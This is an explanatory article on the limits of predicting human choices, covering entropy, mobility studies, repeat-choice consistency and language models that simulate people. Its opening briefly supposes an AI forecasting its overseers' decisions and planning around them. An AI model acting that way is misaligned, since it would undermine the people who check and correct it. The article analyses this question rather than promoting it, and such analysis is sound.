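# How Predictable Human Choices Are, and What That Means for Overseeing AI

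## What it means to predict a choice

Predicting a human choice means using information about a person or a group to forecast which option they will take. Economists, pollsters and retailers have long done this with surveys and records of past behaviour. Software companies now also use machine-learning models, and some offer large language models (the systems behind chatbots) as stand-ins for survey respondents. How well these methods work varies greatly with the kind of choice, and people disagree about it partly because they use "predictable" to mean several different things.

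The predictability of human choices matters for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) because checking, approving and correcting what AI systems do all involve human choices. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, hypothesises that AI may be the first entity able to predict people better than they can predict it. If that is right, it raises the questions of whether a system that can forecast its overseers' decisions can plan around them, and whether overseers can prevent this by being hard to predict.

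### The four parts of a prediction

"This person is predictable" is an unfinished sentence. It leaves out which choice is at issue, who or what is doing the predicting, what data that predictor has, and how far ahead the forecast reaches. A more formal version comes from Eagle (2005), in *Randomness is Unpredictability*, a philosophical analysis. There a prediction starts from the present state of a system, as far as a particular predictor can make it out, and from a theory and a length of time. It yields a probability for each state the system might be in by then. (The theory counts here as part of the predictor.)

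For example, someone might always drink tea at work from Monday to Thursday and coffee on Friday. The choice to predict is tomorrow's drink, one working day ahead. The predictor might be a colleague or a program, and its data might be a list of past drinks, with or without dates.

Small changes to these parts can turn one question into another. In *Prediction and explanation in social systems*, Hofman, Sharma and Watts (2017) point out that forecasting a film's revenue a week before release is a very different task from forecasting it a year before. They find a similar problem in studies of how far a post will spread on a social network. Some researchers make their forecast before anyone has shared the post, while others watch the early shares first and do much better, yet both groups describe their work as predicting spread. Similarly, a colleague who waits until the jar comes out of the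 cupboard to forecast that someone will choose coffee has already seen part of the outcome.

Stafford (2026), in *Predicting human behaviour*, quotes a company that is developing a model to predict human behaviour "in any situation, at any scale", and counters with an argument by the researcher Dokyun Lee. A flexible enough model can reproduce the situations in its training data and fill in the gaps between them, but this isn't evidence that it can predict behaviour in a situation unlike any of them. Lee adds that nobody can validate a model on such situations because there is no data on them yet. That seems too strong, since researchers can hold back unusual situations during training, or wait and see what people do. But the argument does show that an accuracy figure applies only to the kind of situation in which it was measured. For example, a model that has learned the tea drinker's weekly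 routine perfectly may be no use after the drinker changes jobs.

### Accuracy, baselines and probability forecasts

Accuracy is the share of choices a predictor gets right. A predictor that isn't given the weekday can do no better than predicting "tea" every day, which is right 80% of the time.

The 80% accuracy is no better than the baseline, which is the accuracy of a simple rule such as always guessing the most common choice. Baselines for human behaviour are often high. Hofman and colleagues cite a study of 50,000 mobile phone users who, in any given hour, were at their most-visited location 70% of the time, so always guessing that location would be right 70% of the time. A location model with 75% accuracy therefore improves on the baseline by five percentage points. It would also help to know the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach with the same data (the predictability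 ceiling), but this is hard to estimate.

How accurate predictions look also depends on how researchers set up and score the task. Hofman and colleagues used a single model to predict how far one month of Twitter posts would spread, and varied only the setup and scoring. With one defensible set of choices the predictions looked extremely accurate, but with another the model left 60% of the variation unexplained.

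Accuracy also ignores how sure the predictor was. A probability forecast gives each option a probability, such as 80% for tea, and a scoring rule grades the forecast against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of tea and the result (1 for tea, 0 for coffee), averaged over many days; lower is better. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both rules are "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

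Three forecasters predict tea or coffee each morning without knowing the weekday. One puts tea at 80% every day, another at 60%, and the last at 100%. All three would bet on tea each morning, so all three are 80% accurate. Their Brier scores are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.20. Their logarithmic scores, in base 2, are 0.72, 0.85 and infinity, because the last forecaster gave coffee no chance and the person chose it on Friday. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and here the last two forecasters tie on the Brier score but are far apart on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is more suitable when a single confident mistake would be ruinous.

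Weather forecasters measure skill relative to a baseline. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) divides a model's Brier score by the score from always forecasting the long-run frequency, then subtracts the result from one. On that scale, the 80% forecaster has a skill of zero and a forecaster who knows the weekday has a skill of one. The forecaster who is always certain of tea has a skill of −0.25, which is worse than the baseline despite equal accuracy.

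### Entropy, and what the predictor knows

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a choice before it happens, measured in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit. For options with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the formula is

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

If a person chooses tea with probability 0.8 and coffee with probability 0.2, the entropy of the choice is 0.72 bits. *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024) subtracts the entropy from its maximum, which is one bit for two options, and treats the difference as the information in the person's pattern of choice. Here the difference is 0.28 bits.

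The entropy of 0.72 bits is also the logarithmic score of the forecaster who said 80%. The expected logarithmic score is always the entropy plus a term for the forecaster's own error, which is zero for this forecaster. The forecaster who said 60% scored 0.85 bits, of which 0.72 is entropy and 0.13 comes from having the wrong probability. Better judgement can remove the 0.13, but removing the rest requires more data.

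If the predictor can see a calendar, its accuracy rises to 100% and the entropy falls to zero, although nothing about the drinker has changed. Unpredictability therefore depends on the information the predictor has, and it makes little sense to ask how unpredictable someone is without specifying that information.

A predictor doesn't need the calendar if it has a record of the last four drinks, because coffee always follows four teas in a row. If any of those drinks was coffee, the next will be tea, and if all four were tea, the next will be coffee. A shorter record is enough if it includes a coffee, but if it shows only teas, the next drink could be either.

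| Previous drinks the predictor remembers | Accuracy | Entropy left (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.72 |
| Last one | 80% | 0.65 |
| Last two | 80% | 0.55 |
| Last three | 80% | 0.40 |
| Last four | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy stays the same until the final row, while entropy falls at every step. Judged by accuracy alone, memory would seem useless until the predictor became perfect. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, a mathematical study of such sequences, splits the maximum information in each observation into a part due to randomness and a part due to order. Here, 0.72 of the one bit looks like randomness when the predictor has no memory, but the whole bit is order when it remembers four drinks.

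Other people's data can make someone more predictable. *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (2017) measured the entropy, or uncertainty, of a user's next word given earlier posts, and found that it drops as the calculation includes past posts from more of the user's contacts. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a test for whether one predictor has information that another lacks. Researchers take cases that look identical to the model and check whether a human's predictions still track the outcomes. For example, if a colleague keeps correctly predicting that someone will choose coffee on Fridays, while the model treats all days alike, the colleague has information that the model lacks.

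A single entropy figure can also be misleading. *The predictability of consumer visitation patterns* (2013), a study of shopping records, contrasts a person who impulsively tries new shops with one who routinely spreads purchases over five favourites. By one of the study's measures, both have high entropy despite their very different habits. An entropy estimate can also fail to distinguish a person who is regular from week to week from someone who is predictable on another time-scale, according to the study. This is roughly the tea drinker's situation.

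### Determinism, randomness and control

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* holds that, for humans and other finite predictors, determinism and predictability are "simply not logically connected at all". People have tended to treat the two as one idea since the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position and was uncertain of nothing.

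A choice can be determined and still be unpredictable in practice because, as Eagle notes, measurement and computation have limits. In a chaotic system, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, each further step of the forecast requires an exponential increase in the precision of the initial measurement. The state of the drinker's brain on Monday may determine every cup until Friday, but no colleague could measure that state, and a drinker without habits might always be hard to predict. A choice can also be predictable without being determined. If a drinker let an indeterministic device choose, with a 99% chance of tea, a predictor who always guessed tea would be right 99% of the time. Settling the argument about free will would therefore not tell us how well a machine can predict a reviewer's decision.

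Randomness is harder to separate from unpredictability, and Eagle defines one by the other. Under this definition, an event is random for a predictor when the evidence leaves its probability unchanged. Eagle ties the definition to the best theory available to a community of predictors, so Friday's coffee is not random just because one person lacks a calendar. The same condition answers an objection from the philosopher Timothy Williamson about a chess player who cannot anticipate a much stronger opponent's moves. Those moves are not random, because they follow from the position and a plan, the opponent can foresee them, and the loser can often make sense of them after the game. A reasoned choice can therefore be unpredictable to a particular observer without being random.

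Overseers need to know whether a particular system, with the data it has, can forecast a particular decision, so the notion that matters to them is unpredictability to one individual. Eagle sets this notion aside as having little use, which may be right for an analysis of randomness. One of Eagle's own examples shows that something can be deliberately made unpredictable to one person while others can predict it. In the statistician Ronald Fisher's tea-tasting experiment, a woman says she can taste whether the milk went in first, and the experimenters test her with eight cups in a shuffled order that they know and she must not.

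An observer also cannot tell from a choice alone whether chance produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* gives the example of a coin that shows heads, which happened by chance if someone tossed the coin but not if someone placed it that way. Whether an outcome is due to chance depends on the process that produced it. Similarly, an observer who sees someone drinking tea cannot tell whether they wanted it or flipped a coin for it.

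Predicting a choice is also different from controlling it. Laplace's intelligence foresees a whole life but controls none of it. The colleague who knows about Fridays has no power over what the drinker wants, and an office manager who removes the coffee machine can guarantee tea on Friday without forecasting anything. (Other research covers steering people with and without accurate prediction.) A predictor that cannot change the choice can still use a forecast to adjust its own behaviour. For example, a colleague who dislikes queuing for the coffee machine can go on a Wednesday.

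### One person and many

An individual prediction is about what a particular person will choose, while an aggregate prediction is about how many people will choose something. An aggregate prediction can succeed where an individual one fails. If 1,000 office workers each have an 80% chance of taking tea on a given day, independently of one another, a forecast that a particular worker will take tea will be wrong one day in five, but the total will fall between 775 and 825 on about 95% of days. Eagle finds the same pattern in biology. Where mating is random, nobody can predict which two animals will pair, but the frequencies of types in the population govern the overall rates.

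This depends on people choosing independently, though. If all 1,000 follow the same weekly schedule as the tea drinker, a predictor that doesn't know the day of the week will expect 800 teas every day, but the actual number will be either 1,000 or zero.

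## How upper limits on prediction are estimated

Researchers estimate the upper limit on prediction indirectly, because they can't test every possible predictor. They may measure how repetitive a person's past behavior is, ask people the same question twice, or compare a theory with the best predictor they can build from the same data. Each method depends on assumptions that, if wrong, can make the estimate too high or too low.

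### Entropy and the 93% figure

*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) contains the best-known estimate, based on three months of mobile-phone records from 50,000 people. Whenever someone used their phone, the operator recorded the nearest tower, which served an area of about 3 km² on average. Song and colleagues turned these records into an hourly list of towers for each person and asked how accurately anyone could forecast the next entry from the earlier ones.

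A typical person's list of hourly locations had no entry for about 70% of the hours, because people tend to make calls in short bursts. The researchers therefore extrapolated to estimate the entropy each list would have had without gaps. They tested this method on 100 people whose location they had for every hour. They also dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps.

The entropy estimate uses a technique from data compression. At each point in the list, a program looks for the shortest run of entries starting there that has not occurred before. Someone with a strict routine keeps repeating earlier runs, so these new runs tend to be long. The estimated entropy is the logarithm of the length of the list, divided by the average length of the new runs. For example, a complete three-month list has about 2,160 hourly entries, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 11. If the new runs averaged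 14 entries, the entropy would be about 0.8 bits.

The typical user had an entropy of about 0.8 bits, the same uncertainty as an even choice between 1.74 places. A person equally likely to be at any of 64 towers, roughly the number for a typical user, would have an entropy of six bits.

To turn entropy into accuracy, Song and colleagues used Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. Suppose that the best guess about the next place is right with probability *P*, and that there are *N* places in all. The uncertainty is greatest when the other *N* − 1 places share the remaining probability equally. In that case the entropy is

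*S* = *H*(*P*) + (1 − *P*) log₂(*N* − 1),

where *H*(*P*) is the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities *P* and 1 − *P*, in this case whether the guess is right. The other term is the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong. As *P* rises, the greatest possible entropy falls, so a person with entropy *S* cannot be more predictable than the value of *P* that solves the equation.

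With *S* = 0.8 and *N* = 64, *P* = 0.93 gives 0.37 + 0.42 = 0.79 bits, which is slightly too low. Lowering *P* to 0.928 gives 0.80 bits, so the ceiling is about 93%. The number of places makes little difference here: 75 places would give 93.0%, and 22 would give 91%. Song and colleagues solved the equation separately for each person and found that the ceilings clustered tightly around 93%. Nobody had a ceiling below 80%, and people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

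Song and colleagues' 93% figure is about which phone tower someone is near, not behaviour in general, and no predictor had reached it. The university where most of the team worked nevertheless announced the result under the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (Northeastern University, 2010). Song and colleagues wrote that making predictions was beyond their goals. Their baseline, the 70% that Hofman and colleagues cite, came from guessing the tower a person was most often near at that hour of the week.

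Even when the entropy is correct, Fano's inequality gives only an upper limit on the ceiling, and the true ceiling may be much lower. On two days out of five, the tea drinker's last three drinks were all tea, and the next is equally likely to be tea or coffee. On the other three days, the last three drinks determine the next one. A predictor that uses only those three drinks can therefore be right at most 80% of the time. Its average uncertainty is 0.40 bits, and with two options the equation reduces to *S* = *H*(*P*), which puts the limit at 92%. The limit is too high because the equation uses only the average uncertainty, so it gives the same answer for this person as for someone whose choice has 0.40 bits of uncertainty every day.

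### Staying put and going somewhere new

People stay in one place most of the time, so a predictor can do well by guessing that they won't move. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) tested how much of the 93% limit this tendency explains. It used satellite and network positions from the phones of 604 participants in a study of students in Copenhagen. At about the same scale as the earlier study, with one-hour steps and map squares 1.7 km wide, the estimated upper limit was 95.5%. Guessing that people would stay in the same square was right 88.3% of the time.

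They argue that, for any person, the ceiling approaches 100% as the time step shrinks or the squares grow. For example, a forecast of which continent someone will be on in five minutes is almost always right. *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability* (2020) reports the same dependence for web browsing, where the "places" are websites. Longer time steps lowered the estimated ceiling, and prediction would be perfect if the categories were so broad that every page counted as the same place.

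Ikanovic and Mollgaard then removed the repeated entries, so the task was to forecast the next place someone would move to. This lowered the ceiling to 71.1%. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) found a similar drop with 454 participants from the same Copenhagen study.

| Study | What the predictor must forecast | Accuracy of a simple rule | Estimated ceiling |
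|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Phone tower in the next hour | 70% (usual tower at that hour) | 93% |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | 1.7 km square in the next hour | 88% (stays put) | 96% |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Next place visited | 40% (most common next move) | 71% |
| Cuttone and colleagues | 50 m square in the next 15 minutes | About 70% (stays put) | About 95% |
| Cuttone and colleagues | Next place visited | About 40% (most common next move) | 68% |

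The two Copenhagen analyses use the same data, so they do not confirm each other independently. Cuttone and colleagues point out that students change classrooms several times a week and may have more irregular lives than other people. So the figures might be higher for office workers. But the gap between the two tasks is too large to ignore, and forecasting the next move seems closer to what most people mean by predicting a choice.

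A person's next location is hard to predict partly because it is often new. In Cuttone and colleagues' data, 20–25% of moves were to places that the person had never visited during the study, and people went to about 70% of their places only once. Participants kept visiting about four new places a week, reaching almost 200 in a year. A predictor that picks from a list of known places will be wrong about every first visit, so on average it can't exceed 75–80% accuracy, however regular the other moves are.

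Cuttone and colleagues also tried to predict whether the next stop would be somewhere new, without predicting where. Their best model correctly predicted 65% of first visits, but when it predicted a first visit, it was wrong 70% of the time. They suggest that calendars, emails and class schedules might help, since these can record plans that a location history doesn't contain.

*Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), describes a different correction, to the number of places, *N*. Smith and colleagues objected that people cannot go directly from where they are to every place they have ever visited. For each person, they counted how many different places the person had gone to directly from each location, and used the largest count as *N*. This lowered the estimated ceiling by more than 30% at some combinations of time step and map scale. However, the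 method counts only moves a person has already made, so it may exclude too many possible destinations, given how often people go somewhere new.

### When a model beats the ceiling

Some models have predicted people's movements more accurately than the estimated upper limits, which would be impossible if the estimates were correct. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility*, estimated upper limits for three sets of location records, from Lyon, the Lake Geneva region and Beijing. Of the several kinds of model they then trained on the same records, the most accurate were recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier places as they process a sequence. These reached 76% accuracy where the estimated limit was 50%, 78% where it was 65%, and 70% where it was 43%.

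Kulkarni and colleagues blame the compression technique. It matches runs of places that repeat exactly, so it can miss connections between visits that are far apart. For example, if someone visits a parent every fourth Sunday but does different things in between, the technique may miss the pattern and count the visit as uncertain. This makes the estimated entropy too high and the ceiling too low. Xu and colleagues note that the compression estimate converges on the true entropy as the record grows without limit, but real records cover only months or a few years.

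Kulkarni and colleagues also object that Fano's inequality assumes people's movements have little or no memory. This seems wrong, because the derivation in Xu and colleagues' review lets the next place depend on the whole history. The entropy estimate is the more likely source of the error. Kulkarni and colleagues also calculated each ceiling for a whole dataset rather than person by person, which might explain part of the gap. But an earlier study they describe also exceeded its estimated ceiling. It put the ceiling at 88% for 500,000 phone users, then reached 91% with a simple model that used only the current location.

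The estimated limit can therefore be too high or too low. Fano's inequality can put it well above what any predictor could achieve, while overestimating the entropy can put it below what existing models already achieve. An estimate of 93% is a useful sign that a record contains a lot of regularity, but a better model could still exceed that limit.

### Asking the same question twice

If people answer differently when they face the same choice again, no predictor can be expected to be right every time. *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning* (Sifar and Srivastava) summarises two experiments that measured this self-consistency. University students chose between a safer and a riskier option, such as 20 tokens for certain or a 20% chance of 100 tokens. Each student faced 30 problems a week for three weeks. Half of the problems from the first week were repeated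 in the second week, and the other half in the third.

In one experiment, 58 students read the payoffs and probabilities. In the other, 47 students learned about the options by sampling outcomes before they chose. Sifar and Srivastava measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when answers match no more often than by chance and one when they always match. The typical student who read descriptions had a kappa of 0.25 after both one week and two weeks. Students who sampled outcomes were somewhat more consistent, at 0.40 after one week and 0.32 after two.

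Groups were more consistent than one might expect from these numbers. When students read descriptions, the majority preferred the same kind of option in both rounds for 78–85% of the problems. This range describes majority preferences, so individual students did not necessarily repeat 78–85% of their choices.

Predictions of a person's choices can also be more accurate than that person's repeat rate. Suppose someone answers 100 two-option questions twice and gives the same answer to 75 of them. Using the first answers to predict the second would be right 75% of the time. Predicting the option the person usually prefers on each question would be more accurate, because chance affected the first answers as well.

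If the person picks their preferred option with probability *q* each time, independently, the two answers match when they pick it twice or reject it twice:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.75.

The solution is *q* = (1 + √0.5)/2, or about 85%. A predictor that always predicts the preferred option will be right about 85% of the time, and no predictor can do better without information about the particular occasion.

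This calculation assumes that the person is equally firm about every question. If they always give the same answer to half the questions and choose as if by coin toss on the rest, the repeat rate is still 75%, because all the firm answers match and half of the others do. But the best possible accuracy falls to 75%. As long as the answers are independent, a repeat rate of 75% means the best possible accuracy is between 75% and 85%, depending on how much the person's firmness varies between questions.

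Sifar and Srivastava find it odd that some models predict people's choices better than the same people's earlier choices do. The calculation shows that a good model should do this. Their evidence for such a gap is also weaker than it first appears. A standard model agreed with individual choices from an earlier prediction tournament at a kappa of 0.43 to 0.51, well above the 0.25 between the students' own earlier and later choices. When they ran the model on the students' choices, it reached only 0.23. They suggest that researchers had fitted the model too closely to the tournament data.

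The students' low consistency is also partly a result of the experiment's design. The two options in each problem had equal expected value, so many of the choices were probably close calls. If a student took the risky option half the time overall, a kappa of 0.25 would mean that the student repeated 62.5% of choices. If the student's preferences were also equally strong in every problem, the upper limit on prediction accuracy would be 75%. People are presumably more consistent when one option is clearly better.

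Independence is the weakest assumption. A student who remembers an earlier answer and sticks to it will have a higher repeat rate, even if the original answer was nearly random, so the rate overstates how predictable the choice was. Someone who changes their mind between rounds for good reasons will have a lower rate, which can understate predictability because a predictor that knew the reasons might have foreseen the change.

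Expert judgements can be inconsistent too. Sifar and Srivastava cite a test-retest kappa of 0.47 for diagnoses of depression under the current psychiatric manual, while reported scores for models that predict such diagnoses from speech or brain recordings are close to 0.9 out of 1. The two numbers are on different scales, so they are not directly comparable. But if a second assessment would often change the diagnosis, a model that reproduces the original one almost perfectly may be fitting noise in that assessment. Repeating some of the assessments would help show whether it is.

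### Completeness

At the hourly scale in Copenhagen, a theory of movement with 92% accuracy would sound impressive, but guessing that everyone stays put is already right 88.3% of the time. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan proposed a measure called completeness, which is the share of the predictable variation that a theory captures. It compares the theory's error with the error of a baseline and with the lowest error that any predictor could achieve with the same data:

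completeness = (baseline error − theory's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

Here the baseline error is 11.7%, the theory's error is 8%, and the lowest possible error is 4.5% if the estimated ceiling of 95.5% is correct. The theory removes 3.7 of the 7.2 percentage points of error that can be removed, so its completeness is 51%. A theory can also have high completeness but poor accuracy if the data don't contain enough information for more accurate predictions.

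The lowest possible error is hard to estimate. One way is to sort past cases into groups that look identical in the data and predict the most common choice in each group. With enough cases in every group, no other predictor that uses the same information can do better. But the number of groups grows very quickly as the data include more detail. A record of someone's last four drinks has 16 possible patterns of tea and coffee, while a record of the last 20 has more than a million. Most groups would then contain one case or none, and the prediction for a group with one case always matches that case, even if it would fail on new ones. Researchers therefore have to test the predictions on new data or use only a few variables.

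Completeness also depends on what the researchers chose to record. If they added each person's calendar and the lowest possible error fell from 4.5% to 1%, the completeness of the same theory would fall from 51% to 35%, although its predictions would be as good as before. The other ceilings also apply to only one kind of data. The 93% applies to a history of phone towers, and the 85% applies to a predictor that knows someone's usual preferences but nothing about their day.

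### Why past behaviour may not settle future behaviour

Like an accuracy figure, an upper limit applies only to the kind of situation the data came from, and more data of the same kind may not show what someone will do in a different kind of situation. Suppose a manager has rejected every payment above $10,000, all to new suppliers, and approved the rest, all to established suppliers. The manager might object to large payments or to new suppliers. Both explanations fit every past decision, but they give opposite forecasts for a large payment to an established supplier.

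Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) analyse this problem mathematically in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. Their work is motivated by AI safety, but their results concern any agent that chooses actions according to its beliefs and goals. They present no data on people. They assume that the agent has an internal model of cause and effect and chooses the action with the best expected result according to that model. They also assume that its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct in the setting where observers have watched it. The observers can see what the agent does and what happens, but not the internal model.

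The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Among patients whose blood pressure is naturally at a certain level, B always works and A works half the time. The system then has to treat patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at that same level. We can't safely predict that it will choose B, because patients who reach that level naturally may differ in other ways from patients who reach it because of a drug, and the past cases cannot show whether those differences matter.

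Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that match the past cases equally well. In one, treatment B works for 80% of the patients on the new drug and treatment A for 20%. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%. An observer who has seen everything the system did, and every result, cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

Past behaviour is sometimes more informative than this. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if observers can rule out at least one action, and "strongly predictable" if they can rule out all but one. They derive an exact condition for each. Roughly, observers can rule out actions more easily when the new circumstances were already common in the old setting. Watching the agent in several settings also narrows the possibilities. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the nature of the change is completely unspecified,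 observers can't rule out any action from its past behaviour.

Unlike these idealised agents, people make mistakes about the effects of their actions and do not always choose what they expect to be best. That probably makes them harder to predict from behaviour alone. When Bellot and colleagues let the medical system's beliefs be slightly wrong, a wider range of preferences was consistent with its past behaviour. But predictors of people often have other evidence besides behaviour. The manager's colleagues, for instance, could ask why the large payments were rejected.

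## How well individual choices are predicted today

The best published predictors do well on choices that resemble thousands of earlier ones, but much worse at predicting a shopper's next click or how a family will fare over the next few years. Their scores are hard to compare because researchers use different baselines, and some of the most widely quoted percentages don't measure how often a predictor is right.

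### Choices in laboratory experiments

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model of the same name that predicts what people choose in psychology experiments. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. The researchers collected 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments and rewrote each experiment as text. In one common type of experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, like a gambler facing two slot machines. The text for such an experiment contains the instructions, every choice and every payout.

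Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. They left its existing parameters unchanged and added a small set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, which they trained to give a higher probability to the choices people had made. Errors in predicting the rest of the text, such as the instructions, didn't count. They trained on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested on the other 10%.

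The measure is the logarithmic score, this time with natural logarithms. Lower is better, and a random guess between two options scores 0.69. On new participants, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. Models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment averaged 0.56, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, because *e*^(−0.44) is 0.64. This is different from predicting 64% of choices correctly. The forecaster who puts tea at 80% every day is right on 80% of days but scores 0.50, which converts to a typical probability of 61%.

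By coincidence, 64% is also the overall accuracy that Live Science's *New AI system can 'predict human behavior in any situation'* reported for Centaur. In Binz and colleagues' paper, the 64% comes from a single game in which participants guess what another player will do. Centaur took a participant's place and guessed correctly 64% of the time when the other player was human and 35% when it was an artificial agent. The original participants had also found the artificial agent harder to guess. The test was meant to show that Centaur shares this weakness, and it is weak evidence of how often Centaur predicts people correctly in the other experiments.

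Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data. One kept the structure of a training experiment but changed the story, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. Another offered three slot machines instead of two. A third used logical reasoning problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data.

| What was new in the test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
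|---|---|---|---|
| The participants | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| The story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| The number of options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| The kind of problem | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | None |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because giving a high probability to the option a person chose is harder when there are more options, but the extra training improved predictions in every row. The three-option test was only partly new, since the training data included similar experiments with two options and with more than three. The reasoning problems are a better test of how well Centaur predicts choices in unfamiliar tasks, and its advantage over ordinary Llama on them was smaller relative to the score.

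### Does Centaur understand the task?

A model can score well in these tests without understanding the experiment. When Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice, its input includes the previous 49. If someone has picked the left-hand machine nine times in a row, "left again" is a good guess whatever the instructions were. Critics suspect that Centaur relies on such regularities. Researchers can test this directly by removing or replacing the instructions and checking whether the predictions change as a person's choices would.

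Binz and colleagues also had Centaur take part in experiments by itself, which made it harder to rely on a participant's habits because the only earlier choices in its input were its own. In a slot-machine experiment, it earned about as much as people do and was about as willing to try the machine it knew less about. In another experiment, different runs used different learning strategies, in a mixture like the one found among human participants. So Centaur can do more than copy a real person's last few choices. But it had trained on both kinds of experiment, so it may have learned what people usually do in them without learning to follow new instructions.

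There is also some evidence that Centaur is less certain about choices that people find harder. People tend to take longer to choose when several options seem about equally good, so Binz and colleagues used nearly four million response times to test whether people were slower when Centaur was less certain. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty explained 58% of the variation in response times, compared with 40% when it was based on Llama's uncertainty and 38% when it was based on that of the specialised models. Some of the 58% reflects stable differences between people or experiments, which the statistical model also takes into account.

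*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions a different inference, that a model which matches people's behaviour also shares their mental processes. Brenden Lake, a researcher at New York University, likewise asked in comments to Live Science whether Centaur models those processes or is "just mimicking the outcomes". Binz largely conceded that the question is open, telling the outlet that the team has "a big black box model that predicts human behavior really well".

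For forecasting, the mechanism matters mainly when circumstances change and old habits stop applying. Binz's statement that Centaur can predict behaviour "in any situation described in natural language" therefore goes beyond the evidence, which comes from experiments, most of them with a short list of permitted answers. The only information Centaur is given about a participant is their earlier behaviour in the experiment, although the team hopes to add details such as age and personality.

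### Survey answers from simulated people

Other researchers give a language model a lot of information about one person and ask it to answer as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults, chosen to match the population on characteristics such as age, race and party. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then filled in surveys and played games for money, and did both again two weeks later.

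To simulate a participant, the researchers gave the model that person's interview transcript, survey answers or both, and told it to imitate them. In the current version of the study, the model is Claude Opus 5.5. The main test was 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers withheld these answers from the model and removed questions that overlapped too closely with the interview or with other parts of the survey.

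The project is best known for a figure of 85%, which *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still cites. This figure is the accuracy of the interview-based simulations divided by the participants' self-consistency. In the revised results, accuracy is 69.4% and self-consistency is 79.5%, so the ratio is 87%.

The division allows for people's own inconsistency, but the result is easy to misread as the share of answers the simulation gets right. It also makes weak predictors look good. Always guessing the most common answer in the sample is right 59.3% of the time, which becomes 75% after the division. As with completeness, a more informative measure is how much of the gap between this baseline and the participants' self-consistency a predictor closes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Park and colleagues' accuracy figures.

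| Predictor | Accuracy | Divided by self-consistency | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Claude, demographics only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Claude, interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude, survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Claude, interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Model trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
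| The participant, two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Knowing someone's age, race, party and similar traits barely improved predictions, although many researchers build simulated respondents from these traits. A long interview provided half of the possible improvement, and so did a set of survey answers. Using both worked better than using either alone, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks.

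The most accurate predictor in the table was Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model that Park and colleagues trained on other participants' answers to the test questions. Without that training, its accuracy was 69.0%. A conventional machine-learning method that used demographics and survey answers, and also learned from other people's answers, reached 72.6%, about the same as Claude with both sources. So when many people have already answered a question, this level of accuracy doesn't require a large language model. Claude has the advantage of not needing these answers, so it can also predict answers to questions that nobody in the study has answered.

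Adding interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in the games, where participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner who might not. The simulations' average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with interviews and surveys added. When the researchers used people's earlier decisions to predict their later ones, the error was 0.21. The simulations also made more money-maximising choices than the participants did, and the extra information didn't correct this.

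That gap is important because giving away money costs people something, unlike stating an opinion. One explanation is that the interview covered people's lives and views but revealed little about how they behave in this sort of game. Another is that the model applies one fixed pattern of sensible play to everyone. The errors lean in one direction, which seems to favour the second explanation, though both could be true.

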